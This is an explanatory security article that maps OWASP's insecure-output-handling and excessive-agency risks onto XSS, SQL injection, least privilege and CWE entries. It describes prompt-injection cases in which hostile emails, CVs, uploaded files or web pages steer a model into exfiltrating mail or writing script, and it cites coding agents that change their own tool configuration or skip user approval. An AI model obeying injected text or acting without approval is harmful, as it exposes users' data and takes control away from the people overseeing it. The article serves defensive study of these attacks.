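# Insecure Output Handling and Excessive Agency as Classic Application-Security Failures

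## The two OWASP categories and the older flaws they resemble

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an international community that publishes free guidance on software security, including a list of the ten main risks for applications that use a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two of the ten risks resemble flaws that engineers were repairing long before LLMs existed. Insecure output handling, which the list has called "improper output handling" since its 2025 edition, means passing an LLM's output to another component without the validation or encoding that component needs. Excessive agency means giving an LLM-based system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Both risks remain in the list's 2026 edition, as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates top 10 security risks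 for LLM applications*.

Insecure output handling resembles cross-site scripting and SQL injection, in which a web page or database query takes in an outsider's text and a computer executes it. Excessive agency resembles a breach of least privilege, the principle that each program and user should hold only the permissions its task requires. Developers already have tested repairs for these older flaws, which will suffice if the resemblance is real but will otherwise leave a vulnerability that nobody is watching.

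### One request through a small application

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant on an online shop's website where a parcel is. The shop's server combines the question with the developer's instructions and sends them to the model as one text, called the prompt. The model cannot look anything up by itself, but it can reply with a request to call a tool, which is a function the developer has made available to it, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends mail. In this case, ordinary code on the server runs a tool that looks up the order in the shop's database. The server adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then writes an answer, which the server puts into a web page for the customer's browser to display. A system like this, in which an LLM chooses and calls tools to carry out a task, is called an agent.

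On this route, the database parses and runs the query, and the browser parses the page and runs any script in it. Security engineers call such a component a sink, meaning that it interprets the text it receives as markup, code, a query or a request. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, is another example. The model's output reaches both sinks in the shop, because its answer becomes part of the page and the order number it puts in the tool call becomes part of the query.

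Other people's text can steer that output. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM depart from its developer's or user's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in material the LLM reads, such as a web page or an email. In the shop, a stranger could inject a prompt by getting a delivery note into the order record. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in his CV directing a recruiter's LLM to approve him. He explains that the model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other text. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give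 priority to instructions or by marking off the outside text, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

### What OWASP puts under each heading

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines its category as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of an LLM's outputs before they go on to other components. Because a user's input can control the output, an application that passes it on unchecked gives the user indirect access to those components. OWASP's examples differ mainly in where the output goes. Unchecked output can run an attacker's commands on the server if passed to a shell, run as script in a browser, or alter a database query. It can also form a file path that leads outside the intended folder, or put phishing content in an email template. The damage is greater when the LLM has privileges that the end user lacks.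 The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* calls the results "classic security issues". OWASP's first remedy fits that view, since it is to treat the model as any other user and validate its output.

Excessive agency starts from the action, not the text. According to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, it is the vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, whatever made the model go wrong. The trigger may be prompt injection or another agent under an attacker's control. It may equally be a poor model, or a harmless but badly written prompt. OWASP gives three root causes:

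- Excessive functionality: the agent needs to read documents, but its tool can also change and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a tool that only reads data logs in to the database with an account that may also write and delete. In another version, a tool meant to serve one user logs in with an account that can open every user's files.
- Excessive autonomy: a tool deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

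One of OWASP's scenarios combines excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. A personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox to summarize incoming mail, but the developer has picked a ready-made tool that can also send mail. An attacker sends an email containing an indirect prompt injection, which makes the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP recommends addressing the excessive functionality with a tool that can only read mail. It recommends addressing the excessive permissions by connecting the tool with read-only access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. It recommends addressing the excessive autonomy by having the user review every draft and press "send" themselves.

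Any of these remedies would have kept the mail from being sent, but they are not equally good. Removing the tool's ability to send takes away nothing the user needs, since summarizing doesn't require it. Read-only access also makes the mail service block sending, even if the developer overlooks a send function in the tool. Manual approval leaves that function in place and relies on a person to check every draft carefully. A limit on how many messages the tool may send per hour, which OWASP also mentions, only reduces the damage. With all of these remedies, the hostile email still reaches the model and can distort the summary.

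OWASP separates the two categories by noting that insecure output handling concerns insufficient scrutiny of outputs. In the shop, putting an answer into the page unencoded is insecure output handling, while an order-lookup tool that could also delete orders is excessive agency. Some cases fit both categories, though. In one of OWASP's own scenarios for output handling, a chatbot's model passes its response, unvalidated, to a component that also offers administrative functions, and the component shuts down for maintenance. Either validating the response or removing the administrative functions from the component would have prevented the shutdown.

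### Cross-site scripting, SQL injection and their repairs

A web page mixes text for the reader with markup and script for the browser. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw in which the page includes untrusted text without encoding it, so the visitor's browser runs it as script. The script acts inside the visitor's session with that site, so an attacker can use it to impersonate the user, watch what they do or steal data, according to OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The main repair is output encoding, which means rewriting text so that the sink displays or stores it instead of executing it. For ordinary page text, the server replaces five characters that have a meaning in markup. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a less-than sign instead of reading it as the start of a tag.

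The right encoding depends on where the text will appear, because browsers parse page text, attributes, scripts, stylesheets and web addresses differently. OWASP therefore wants developers to encode as close as possible to the point of display. A filter on incoming text cannot choose the right encoding because the destination is still unknown. In a few places, such as directly inside a script, even encoded text is unsafe. Encoding also destroys formatting, so an application that lets users write bold text or headings needs a sanitizer, which strips dangerous markup and keeps the rest. The same applies to the many LLM applications that display the model's answers with formatting.

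SQL injection is the same mistake with a different sink. Programs query most databases in SQL. If a program builds a query by pasting in a visitor's text, an attacker can enter text that changes the query's structure, and may then read or alter the whole database. The fix is a parameterized query, also called a prepared statement, in which the program first gives the database a fixed query with a placeholder and then supplies the value separately. In an example from GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022), the fixed query selects the account balance of the user whose name equals the placeholder, and the program then supplies the customer's name. The database compares that name with its records and never treats it as an instruction, whatever characters it contains.

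That fixes the root cause, and David C credits better defaults and better approaches, after a decade of breaches, with making SQL injection rare on websites. But OWASP's *C3*, a 2018 page of advice to developers, cautions that certain parts of a query cannot take a placeholder, so the developer has to check the text there against exact permitted values or escape it by hand.

The third remedy is a content security policy (CSP), which works in the browser. *Content Security Policy Level 2* (2014), from the web standards consortium W3C, describes how a website declares the sources from which it expects to load scripts and other resources, and how the browser blocks everything else. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) presents CSP as defence in depth, a second layer that limits the harm when encoding misses an injection but does not replace validation and encoding.

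OWASP's remedies for improper output handling include encoding suited to the destination, prepared statements for every database operation that involves LLM output, and a strict content security policy. None of these was devised for LLMs. OWASP's *C4*, from 2018, already called contextual encoding a crucial technique against XSS. The remedies carry over because they act on the sink, the component that receives the output. Browsers and databases can handle commands separately from data, and encoding and the placeholders in prepared statements rely on that separation. An LLM has no such separation, so no comparable remedy is available for the prompt.

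### Four principles from 1975

The remedies for excessive agency are older still. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with shared computers. At the time nobody knew how to build a large system without security flaws, and the principles were meant to reduce their number and severity. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded them as warnings more than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Four of the eight are relevant to agents.

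Least privilege requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder intended it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle applies whether or not there is an attacker, just as OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies regardless of what made the model go wrong. Least privilege also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. When OWASP (2026) announced its latest list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, similarly argued that security must assume AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can reach.

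Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Relying on the remembered result of an earlier check is suspect because the authority may have changed since. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is the hard part with an agent. When the shop's tool queries the database, the request comes from the server's account, but it may have been prompted by the customer, the developer or the stranger who wrote the delivery note.

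Separation of privilege means that a mechanism requires two keys instead of one, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. User approval applies this principle to an agent, since the model proposes an action and a person must approve it. A second approval by the same model would hardly count as a separate key, because the model would be reading the same hostile text.

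Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The principle makes mistakes easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting permission rejects someone who should have access, and that person complains, while a faulty rule for forbidding something lets someone in unnoticed. David C's warning about filters that look for known attack phrases is a modern instance, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an attack to get past a list of forbidden wordings.

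OWASP lists eight remedies for excessive agency. The last is general secure coding, with a focus on sanitizing inputs. The table matches the other seven to the principles. OWASP explicitly names complete mediation, and the other pairings are based on what each remedy does.

| OWASP's remedy | OWASP's example | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the agent fewer tools | No tool for fetching web addresses if the job does not need one | Least privilege |
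| Cut each tool down to the functions it needs | A tool for summarizing mail can read it but not delete or send it | Least privilege |
| Avoid open-ended tools | A tool that writes a file, in place of one that runs any shell command | Least privilege, fail-safe defaults |
| Limit the tool's permissions on other systems | Read access to the products table and to nothing else in the database | Least privilege |
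| Act in the user's own context | A tool that reads a user's code logs in as that user, with the narrowest scope | Least privilege |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | The tool that publishes a social media post first asks the user | Separation of privilege |
| Leave authorization to the downstream system, not the LLM | The system checks every request from a tool against its security policy | Complete mediation |

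Three further terms describe how a program comes to hold and misuse authority. Ambient authority is permission that a program can use just because of the identity it runs under, without specifying which permission it is using or for whom. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority for a party who lacks it. In security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specified access to it, not a measure of what a model can do. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to a ticket.

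### Three questions for each failure

Three questions determine whether a failure in an LLM application is an older flaw in a new setting: whether a catalogued weakness already describes the fault, whether the established fix for that weakness would have prevented the failure, and what problems remain after the fix. The usual catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), in which the American non-profit MITRE collects the underlying faults that lead to vulnerabilities. When a script reaches the shop's page through an unencoded answer, the fault is XSS. Encoding would have prevented it, but the encoded answer may still be false or steered by an outsider.

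The second question matters most, because a shared remedy is better evidence of a shared flaw than a shared name is. Names spread by analogy. The term "prompt injection", for example, dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, and David C has found that many professionals with a background in web security think the two are the same kind of problem. He calls the comparison dangerous because it raises hopes of a fix as complete as the parameterized query. A remedy is harder to extend by analogy, because it acts at a specific place. If encoding stops a script whether a person or a model wrote it, the flaw is in how the application passes text to the browser, and the model's role is incidental.

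This test gives the strongest evidence when the fix is narrow and the application still does its job afterwards. Taking away all of an agent's tools would prevent every misuse of a tool, whatever the cause, so it would not help identify the cause. Least privilege is less crude but also broad, because it limits the harm from almost any failure, old or new. Even then, an agent whose permissions fit its task exactly can still use them for the wrong person.

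## How OWASP and MITRE have classified the two categories, 2023 to 2026

OWASP ranks risks to help teams decide what to work on first, while MITRE catalogues faults so that people who find the same mistake in different programs can give it the same number. Since 2023, OWASP has moved insecure output handling down its list and excessive agency up. MITRE refers analysts to weaknesses much older than LLM applications for most of what the two categories contain.

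### Three editions of the OWASP list

The first edition of OWASP's list, from 2023, ranked insecure output handling second, behind prompt injection, and excessive agency eighth. The 2025 edition ranked them fifth and sixth. The 2026 edition, released in August according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, ranked excessive agency third and output handling last. In SC Media's ordering, only prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information rank above excessive agency.

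| Edition | Output handling | Excessive agency | Change in scope or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2nd | 8th | Insecure plugin design has its own entry, in 7th place |
| 2025 | 5th | 6th | OWASP folds insecure plugin design into both categories |
| 2026 | 10th | 3rd | Output handling also covers insecure code from AI assistants, and incident data count towards the ranking |

The two categories have kept nearly the same names, but what they cover has changed. A comparison by the consultancy Elevate Consult shows that in 2025 OWASP split its entry on plugins, the add-ons through which early chatbots reached outside services, between the two. The split makes sense, because a plugin can fail either by accepting the model's text without checking it or by being able to do too much. In 2026 OWASP widened output handling again to include the insecure code that AI assistants write in large quantities,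 as the security company DeepStrike points out, so the category grew even as its rank fell.

Redefining a category can also move it up the list. The web-security company Invicti says "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth to sixth place because OWASP, which used to treat it as denial of service, now stresses that an attacker can cheaply cause very expensive computation. Differences in rank between editions therefore partly reflect changes in definition.

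### Votes, incidents and what a rank means

Before 2026, OWASP's ranking was based on what practitioners saw in their work. For the latest edition, OWASP added data from 7,714 real-world AI security incidents. CyberSaint reports that the incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and a community vote for the other three quarters.

With these weights, the vote can easily outweigh the incident record. Suppose both are scored from 0 to 1, so a category's total is 0.75 times its vote score plus 0.25 times its incident score. If voters give one category 0.8 and another 0.6, the first starts 0.15 ahead. The second can tie only if its incident score is 0.6 higher, more than half the scale.

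In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, names excessive agency as the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. If he is right, its third place has stronger support than a vote alone would give it. But Zenity sells security for AI agents, and the announcement gives no incident count for any category, so readers cannot check the agreement. Steve Wilson attributes the shift to AI moving from models that generate content to agents that act, which would make excessive agency more common even if developers had not become more careless.

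The fall of output handling is harder to interpret. Ranks are relative, so a category drops when others rise. If developers began to ship agents with broad permissions but kept displaying answers the same way, output handling would drop in the list even though unencoded pages were as vulnerable as before. Incident data may also miss some cases, because a person who reports that script from a chatbot's answer ran in a visitor's browser may well file it as ordinary XSS, and someone collecting AI incidents might never see it.

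The older flaws persist in other software. MITRE publishes a yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. It based the 2025 list on 39,080 CVEs, the numbered public records of individual vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. XSS kept first place and SQL injection rose to second, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* reports. Missing authorization climbed five places to fourth, and operating-system command injection and code injection both made the top ten.

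David C can still be right that SQL injection has become rare on websites, because MITRE's list draws on published vulnerabilities in all kinds of software and doesn't measure how many websites are vulnerable. But a flaw that has had a complete fix for decades can remain common wherever developers don't apply it, and new LLM applications are an obvious place for that to happen.

On December 9, 2025, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which overlaps with its LLM list. According to CyberSaint, the LLM list covers model behavior, including data leakage and output handling, while the agentic list covers autonomous behavior, including goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse. OWASP intends developers to use both. Excessive agency does not fit this division well, because it is on the LLM list but concerns what an agent can do.

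One way to distinguish the two lists is by when the problem arises. A developer creates excessive agency by giving a mail-summarizing agent the ability to send mail. Tool misuse occurs later, when the agent sends something it shouldn't. Invicti notes that one entry in the 2026 edition refers readers to the agentic list for cases where the model is an actor and not just a component. OWASP has also expanded the edition's mappings to the agentic list and the CWE.

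### MITRE's entry for unvalidated model output

MITRE describes weaknesses at several levels of abstraction. A pillar is a broad theme, such as improper neutralization (failing to make special characters in a text harmless). A base weakness, such as XSS, is specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it. When someone reports a vulnerability, an analyst maps it to the entry that describes its root cause, preferably at the base level.

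MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", is a base weakness under the neutralization pillar. Members of CWE's AI working group wrote it in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it that July, intending to add to it later. It applies when a product uses a generative AI component whose output nobody can directly control, and doesn't sufficiently check that the output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. This is broader than insecure output handling. If the shop's assistant insulted a customer, the insult would breach a content policy and fit CWE-1426, even though no sink had executed it and encoding wouldn't help.

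MITRE nevertheless discourages analysts from mapping real vulnerabilities to this entry. The reasons it gives are that the entry may change considerably and that people often misinterpret it. It wants analysts to investigate first whether a well-known weakness is the root cause, and suggests three in particular:

- CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output, if the product should have encoded the model's output. The shop's unencoded answer belongs here.
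- CWE-94, code injection, if the product feeds the output directly to a component that parses and executes code.
- CWE-77, command injection, for most cases of prompt injection in which an attacker adds prompts to the model's input or output.

The CWE entry a developer follows can affect the repair they choose. Under CWE-1426, MITRE cites a real vulnerability in a graphical interface for ChatGPT, which validated what users typed but not what the model returned, leading to XSS. MITRE treats this as a chain from CWE-1426 to CWE-79, the entry for XSS. Under CWE-1426 it recommends running the component without privileges, comparing outputs by meaning, monitoring them with a separate component and training the model on good and bad examples, but it does not recommend output encoding. A developer who followed only these recommendations might install a filter that catches most hostile answers, whereas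 encoding at the browser would have stopped the script in all of them.

In the entry's 2025 text, MITRE observed that many vulnerabilities described as prompt injection look like typical injection attacks, except that the dangerous text comes from the model and not directly from the attacker. It compared them to second-order SQL injection, in which a program safely stores an attacker's text in its database. The text takes effect later, when another part of the program retrieves it, trusts it because it came from the database, and pastes it into a query. In an LLM application, the model takes the place of the stored record because it appears to be an internal source, but its text depends on an outsider.

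The comparison holds for the repair but not for detection. A parameterized query at the second step prevents second-order SQL injection wherever the text came from, and it works equally well on text from a model. A reviewer can trace stored text from the web form to the query because the database returns it unchanged. A model rewrites what it reads, so a dangerous output may look nothing like the input that led to it. For CWE-1426, MITRE recommends attacking the running product with known techniques adapted to the model, along with reviewing the design.

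### Unnecessary privileges and excessive agency

MITRE covers excessive agency under an existing entry, *CWE-250*, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which has been in the catalogue since 2006 and lists Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper among its references. The entry applies when a product performs an operation at a higher privilege level than the minimum required, which creates new weaknesses or makes the consequences of others worse. By version 4.20, released in April 2026, MITRE had listed "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term for CWE-250. MITRE also warns in a note that designers of AI agents might use components with more privileges than the user intends. Analysts may map vulnerabilities to CWE-250 freely.

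Two of MITRE's examples, both about phone apps, show how well the older entry fits. One app looks up the user's location to set the time zone, although the phone already supplies it. OWASP would call this excessive functionality. Another app requests the user's precise location to find out which US state they are in, when an approximate location would do. This corresponds to excessive permissions.

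In explaining the alternate term, MITRE mentions excessive functionality and excessive permissions but not excessive autonomy, the last of OWASP's root causes. It adds that the term might apply to several weaknesses. Excessive autonomy could hardly fit under CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges. For example, an agent that tidies a user's files needs permission to delete them, and it might delete the wrong ones without asking. Its privileges would be no higher than the job required, so the fault would be that the user had no chance to refuse the deletion.

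Applying CWE-250 also requires knowing the minimum privileges a program needs. If the program has a fixed job, an engineer can list its operations and grant permission for those. An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language may need to send mail for one request and only read it for the next. Its developer could grant the permissions for every request that might come, or only those for the current one. The entry is compatible with either choice, and MITRE remarks in a maintenance note that the phrase "least privilege" has "multiple interpretations".

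### Old and new weaknesses in one view

In April 2026 MITRE gathered the entries relevant to AI into a view, a selection from the catalogue for a particular purpose. The view, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448), contains 17 weaknesses in two groups. One group covers weaknesses specific to AI, and the other covers general weaknesses that occur in software that uses AI insecurely but are also frequent in products without AI.

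Thirteen of the 17 are only in the general group, including XSS, code injection, improper output encoding, unnecessary privileges and missing authorization. One is only in the AI-specific group: the failure of automated recognition systems to handle inputs, such as images, that someone has altered so the system misidentifies them. The remaining three are in both groups: CWE-1426, CWE-1427 on prompt injection, and CWE-1434 on running a model with settings that produce too many errors.

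This double placement may mean that the missing check is an old mistake and only the source of the unchecked text is new. Read literally, it is a contradiction, because a product without generative AI cannot fail to validate generative output. MITRE says that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath, because much research has focused on the attacks, and it expects to update the view often. In *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, MITRE asks analysts to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that happens to appear there. The two groups do not settle this question, so analysts have to decide it for each vulnerability.

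MITRE and David C also disagree about how much it matters that a model cannot separate instructions from data. MITRE argues that, for the CWE, the distinction between control and data may matter less than people in AI believe. The CWE describes insecure behavior, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data. That approach is reasonable for naming faults consistently, but David C's point is more useful to someone who has to repair them, because parameterized queries work by separating instructions from data.

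CWE-77, the entry on command injection, applies when a product builds a command from outside text without neutralizing the special elements that could change it. In a shell command those elements are known characters, but a prompt has no such set because any sentence can act as an instruction. In CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", MITRE places the fault in how the product constructs the prompt. The title could easily lead a developer to think the input can be properly neutralized.

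### Version 5.0 and human approval

MITRE released version 5.0 of the catalogue on October 28, 2026, along with version 4.21 for organizations whose software still needs the older data format. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) lists 16 new weaknesses, for a total of 956. The two entries closest to OWASP's categories changed little. MITRE's list of differences shows revised research and maintenance notes for CWE-1426 but no new mapping advice, and only platform and reference changes for CWE-250. MITRE also introduced a relationship called "Overlaps" for entries that partly cover the same ground, but CWE-1426's relationships did not change, so it seems to remain in both AI groups.

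The change most relevant to excessive agency is in MITRE's *CWE-356*, although the entry never mentions excessive agency. The entry dates from 2006, when it was titled "Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions". In December 2025, security researcher Eran Segal suggested that MITRE improve its coverage of AI systems that bypass human approval. Version 5.0 renamed the entry "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action" and added "Human-in-the-Loop" as an alternate term. It now applies when a human should authorize a security-critical action, but the product proceeds without properly consulting the user or a stand-in for the user, such as an approval dialogue or a pre-set policy.

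Several of the new examples are AI coding tools. One agent, made for a cloud service, could rewrite the configuration of its own connections to outside tools without asking the user, which led to code execution. Another tool relied on configuration that an outsider might have supplied, so it skipped the dialogue asking the user to confirm that they trust the project.

This entry gives the catalogue a close match for OWASP's excessive autonomy. A tool that deletes documents without asking for confirmation fits the new definition well. But under that definition, a pre-set policy can take the place of a confirmation prompt. If a user once allowed an agent to run all commands unprompted, the product arguably consulted the user, even if nobody foresaw the command that did the damage. The recommended mitigation is also not yet adapted to agents. MITRE advises warning users about dangerous actions,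 and its example is a person about to open a downloaded file. MITRE has not placed the entry in either of its AI groups.

### Different numbers for the same risk

In their own mapping, published in September 2026, Singh and colleagues classified excessive agency differently from MITRE, assigning it to CWE-862 (missing authorization) and CWE-306 (missing authentication). Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party is allowed to make it.

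In OWASP's scenario of the hijacked mail assistant, neither check is missing. The mail service authenticates the agent's account, and that account is authorized to send mail. CWE-250 describes the fault better because the agent has a permission it doesn't need for summarizing. CWE-862 would fit if, for example, the shop's agent could look up any order number without the server checking that the order belonged to the customer. Adding that check would protect other customers' orders, but an equivalent check at the mail service would still let the attacker's message through.

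Singh and colleagues also describe excessive agency as a risk outside conventional web-security frameworks. That is hard to reconcile with their own mapping, since authorization and authentication are standard parts of web security. Both claims could be right about different parts of the category. Surplus permissions are a conventional fault with a conventional remedy, but agents that choose their own actions without asking were less well covered when they wrote, a month before MITRE revised CWE-356.

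The disagreement arises partly because a single failure can involve several weaknesses. In the mail scenario, an analyst could cite CWE-1427 for the hostile email, CWE-250 for the unneeded ability to send, and CWE-356 for the missing approval. All three would be accurate, and each would lead to a different fix. A CWE entry gives a known fault a common name, but it does not mean that a reliable fix exists.

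## Script in a chat page: the DeepSeek case

In late 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger was testing the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, when his browser ran part of the model's answer as script. The page had treated the answer as markup, so the browser could not tell script in the answer from code that DeepSeek's developers had written.

Script in a page can read whatever the site has stored in the browser. *DeepSeek AI*, the account on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that this included a login token, the string by which the site recognizes a user who has already logged in. Anyone who had the token could take over the user's account. An attacker could reach someone else's conversation through DeepSeek's document upload. If a user asked DeepSeek to analyze a stranger's file, an indirect prompt injection in the file could make the model write script into its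 answer. Rehberger showed that such a script could read the token, but did not demonstrate sending it to an outsider.

Rehberger found no dedicated channel for security reports, so he used the "Contact Us" function. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later, and Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024) listed it as patched on December 9. Rehberger does not describe what DeepSeek changed. In August 2025, Cybernews researchers also reported XSS in Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. The attacker could have obtained session cookies, which serve the same purpose as DeepSeek's token, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

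### The advisory of February 2000

The standard warning about XSS is almost 25 years older than the DeepSeek flaw. CERT/CC (2000), a security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, published it with several US government bodies on February 2, 2000, before anyone had reported an attack to the center. Most message boards had long refused or encoded posts containing script that would run in other visitors' browsers. Many other sites overlooked text that they returned only to its sender, who would not knowingly attack themselves but might not have written the text. An attacker could put script into a link, and a user who clicked it would send the script to a trusted site, which returned it in a page. The name "cross-site" comes from one site's code ending up in another site's page.

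An uploaded document works like that link, because the user submits it but somebody else wrote it. Companies still miss this. In July 2026 a security firm reported XSS in its own bank's chatbot, and the bank at first classified it as a flaw that users could exploit only against themselves. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how an outsider could exploit it through an invoice that the customer uploads, or through the reference text on an incoming payment, which takes effect when the customer asks the chatbot about recent transactions.

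In 2000, CERT/CC advised developers to check text while generating the output page, because removing dangerous characters from the input left several risks. A companion guide from the same day, CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, explains that text can enter a site's database by routes other than the web, bypassing any filter on web input. The guide also points out that encoding, unlike filtering, preserves how the text looks, though at the time encoding everything could take a lot of computing power.

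### A bold tag before and after encoding

Suppose the shop's assistant writes an answer that contains `<b>`, the tag that starts bold type, and `</b>`, which ends it.

| | Without encoding | With encoding |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends | `Your parcel is <b>late</b>.` | `Your parcel is &lt;b&gt;late&lt;/b&gt;.` |
| The customer sees | Your parcel is **late**. | Your parcel is `<b>late</b>`. |

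Without encoding, the browser follows HTML instructions in the model's text. Bold type is harmless, but the browser would run a script in the same way. Encoding ensures that the customer sees exactly the characters the model wrote. The server also encodes the ampersand, so an answer explaining what `&lt;` means appears as written.

This encoding is right for ordinary page text, but other characters have special meaning elsewhere in the page. The table draws on CERT/CC's guide and OWASP's current rules.

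| Where the text goes | What can change its meaning | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | `<` starts a tag and `&` starts a character code | Replace the five special characters |
| An attribute, such as an image's title | The quotation mark that ends the value, or a space if the value has no quotation marks | Attribute encoding, always with quotation marks around the value |
| A value within a web address | A space ends the address and `&` separates values | Percent encoding, which turns `<` into `%3C` |
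| A text string in a script | The quotation mark that ends the string, or the tag that ends the script | An encoder made for strings in scripts |

Text sometimes needs two encodings. If a value goes into a web address and that address goes into an HTML attribute, the developer first encodes the value for the address, then encodes the whole address for the attribute.

Encoding does not make a link safe when an outsider can choose its entire address, because some addresses make the browser run script instead of opening a page, even when correctly encoded. OWASP therefore advises developers to accept only http and https addresses. DeepSeek's chat page had this flaw. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* reports that the model's answer contained a link in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and that the page converted it into one that ran script when the user activated it. DeepSeek fixed the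 flaw by sanitizing the Markdown during rendering.

### What the model changes

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) classifies Rehberger's finding as reflected XSS, in which a site returns the dangerous text at once, though here the text passes through an LLM first. If the site had saved the answer, for instance in a support ticket that an employee opens later, the attack would have been stored XSS. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the LLM usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts the model's text, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

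In ordinary reflected XSS, the attacker sends the script itself, so a filter on incoming text can detect it. A model can write the script, decode it or piece it together, so the incoming text may not contain it in a recognizable form. Rehberger expected firewalls and models to reject obvious script, so the uploaded document contained only a disguised version, which the model restored.

The bank's chatbot is even stronger evidence against relying on input filters. European payment references may not contain angle brackets, a stricter limit than most websites could impose on their users, so ordinary XSS by that route is very unlikely. The limit did not prevent XSS through the chatbot, because the model supplied the brackets in its answer.

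Disguised characters were already a problem in 2000, when some browsers recognized alternative byte sequences for `<` if a page did not declare its character set. A server could not know which bytes to look for, so CERT/CC recommended declaring the character set. No comparable setting exists for a model, which can rewrite text in more ways than a developer could list.

Strict filters also damage legitimate text. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the entry for XSS, gives the example of `<3`, the heart people type in chats. A filter that removes the `<` breaks the symbol, while encoding displays it correctly. The same filter would make a chatbot useless for questions about web design. Encoding also doesn't require judging whether text is dangerous or who wrote it. MITRE calls proper encoding the most effective solution and treats input validation as a supplement.

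For the same reason, ordinary code should do the encoding, not the model. Positive Security found that only some answers were encoded when they reached the page, which suggests that no code in the application enforced the encoding. The bank announced a fix two days after the report, and in a quick retest the answers seemed to be encoded every time.

### Output that should be formatted or run

Most chat pages show formatted answers, so they depend on a sanitizer. OWASP warns that changing the text after sanitizing it can undo the protection. Developers must also keep the sanitizer up to date, because researchers regularly find ways around it. Each kind of formatting the page allows gives the sanitizer more to check. CVELogic's *deepseek CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (2)* includes a December 2025 record of XSS in DeepSeek V3.2 through SVG, an image format made of markup that can contain script.

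A user who asks a chatbot for a small web page may want to see it working, and encoding the output would prevent that. GCVE (2025) lists a disputed report of XSS in DeepSeek in which the script ran on a separate domain, which some third parties consider intended behavior. Browsers generally confine a script to its own site's data, so a script on that domain should not be able to read a login token stored for the chat page. If the domain holds nothing valuable, the record describes a sandbox working as intended. CVELogic still lists a severity score of 8.8 for the report, compared with 6.1 for the SVG flaw.

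### Control sequences in a terminal

A terminal is a window where programmers type commands and read the results as text. It also acts on control sequences, which begin with an invisible "escape" character and can change colors, move the cursor or clear the screen. In November 2024 Leon Derczynski described how LLMs can produce such sequences. Rehberger followed up with a small program that sent a file or web page to an OpenAI model and printed the answer. His *Terminal DiLLMa*, on Embrace The Red, shows a hostile web page making the program beep, change colors and clear the screen. Other sequences hid text or wrote to the user's clipboard, which in certain terminals can lead to code execution.

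This is the same fault as in DeepSeek's page, because a program passes the model's text to a component that treats some characters as instructions. The fix is also the same: the program prints control characters in a visible form, so the escape character appears as `^[`, much as the encoded bold tag appears as `<b>`. Rehberger recommends making this the default for LLM output.

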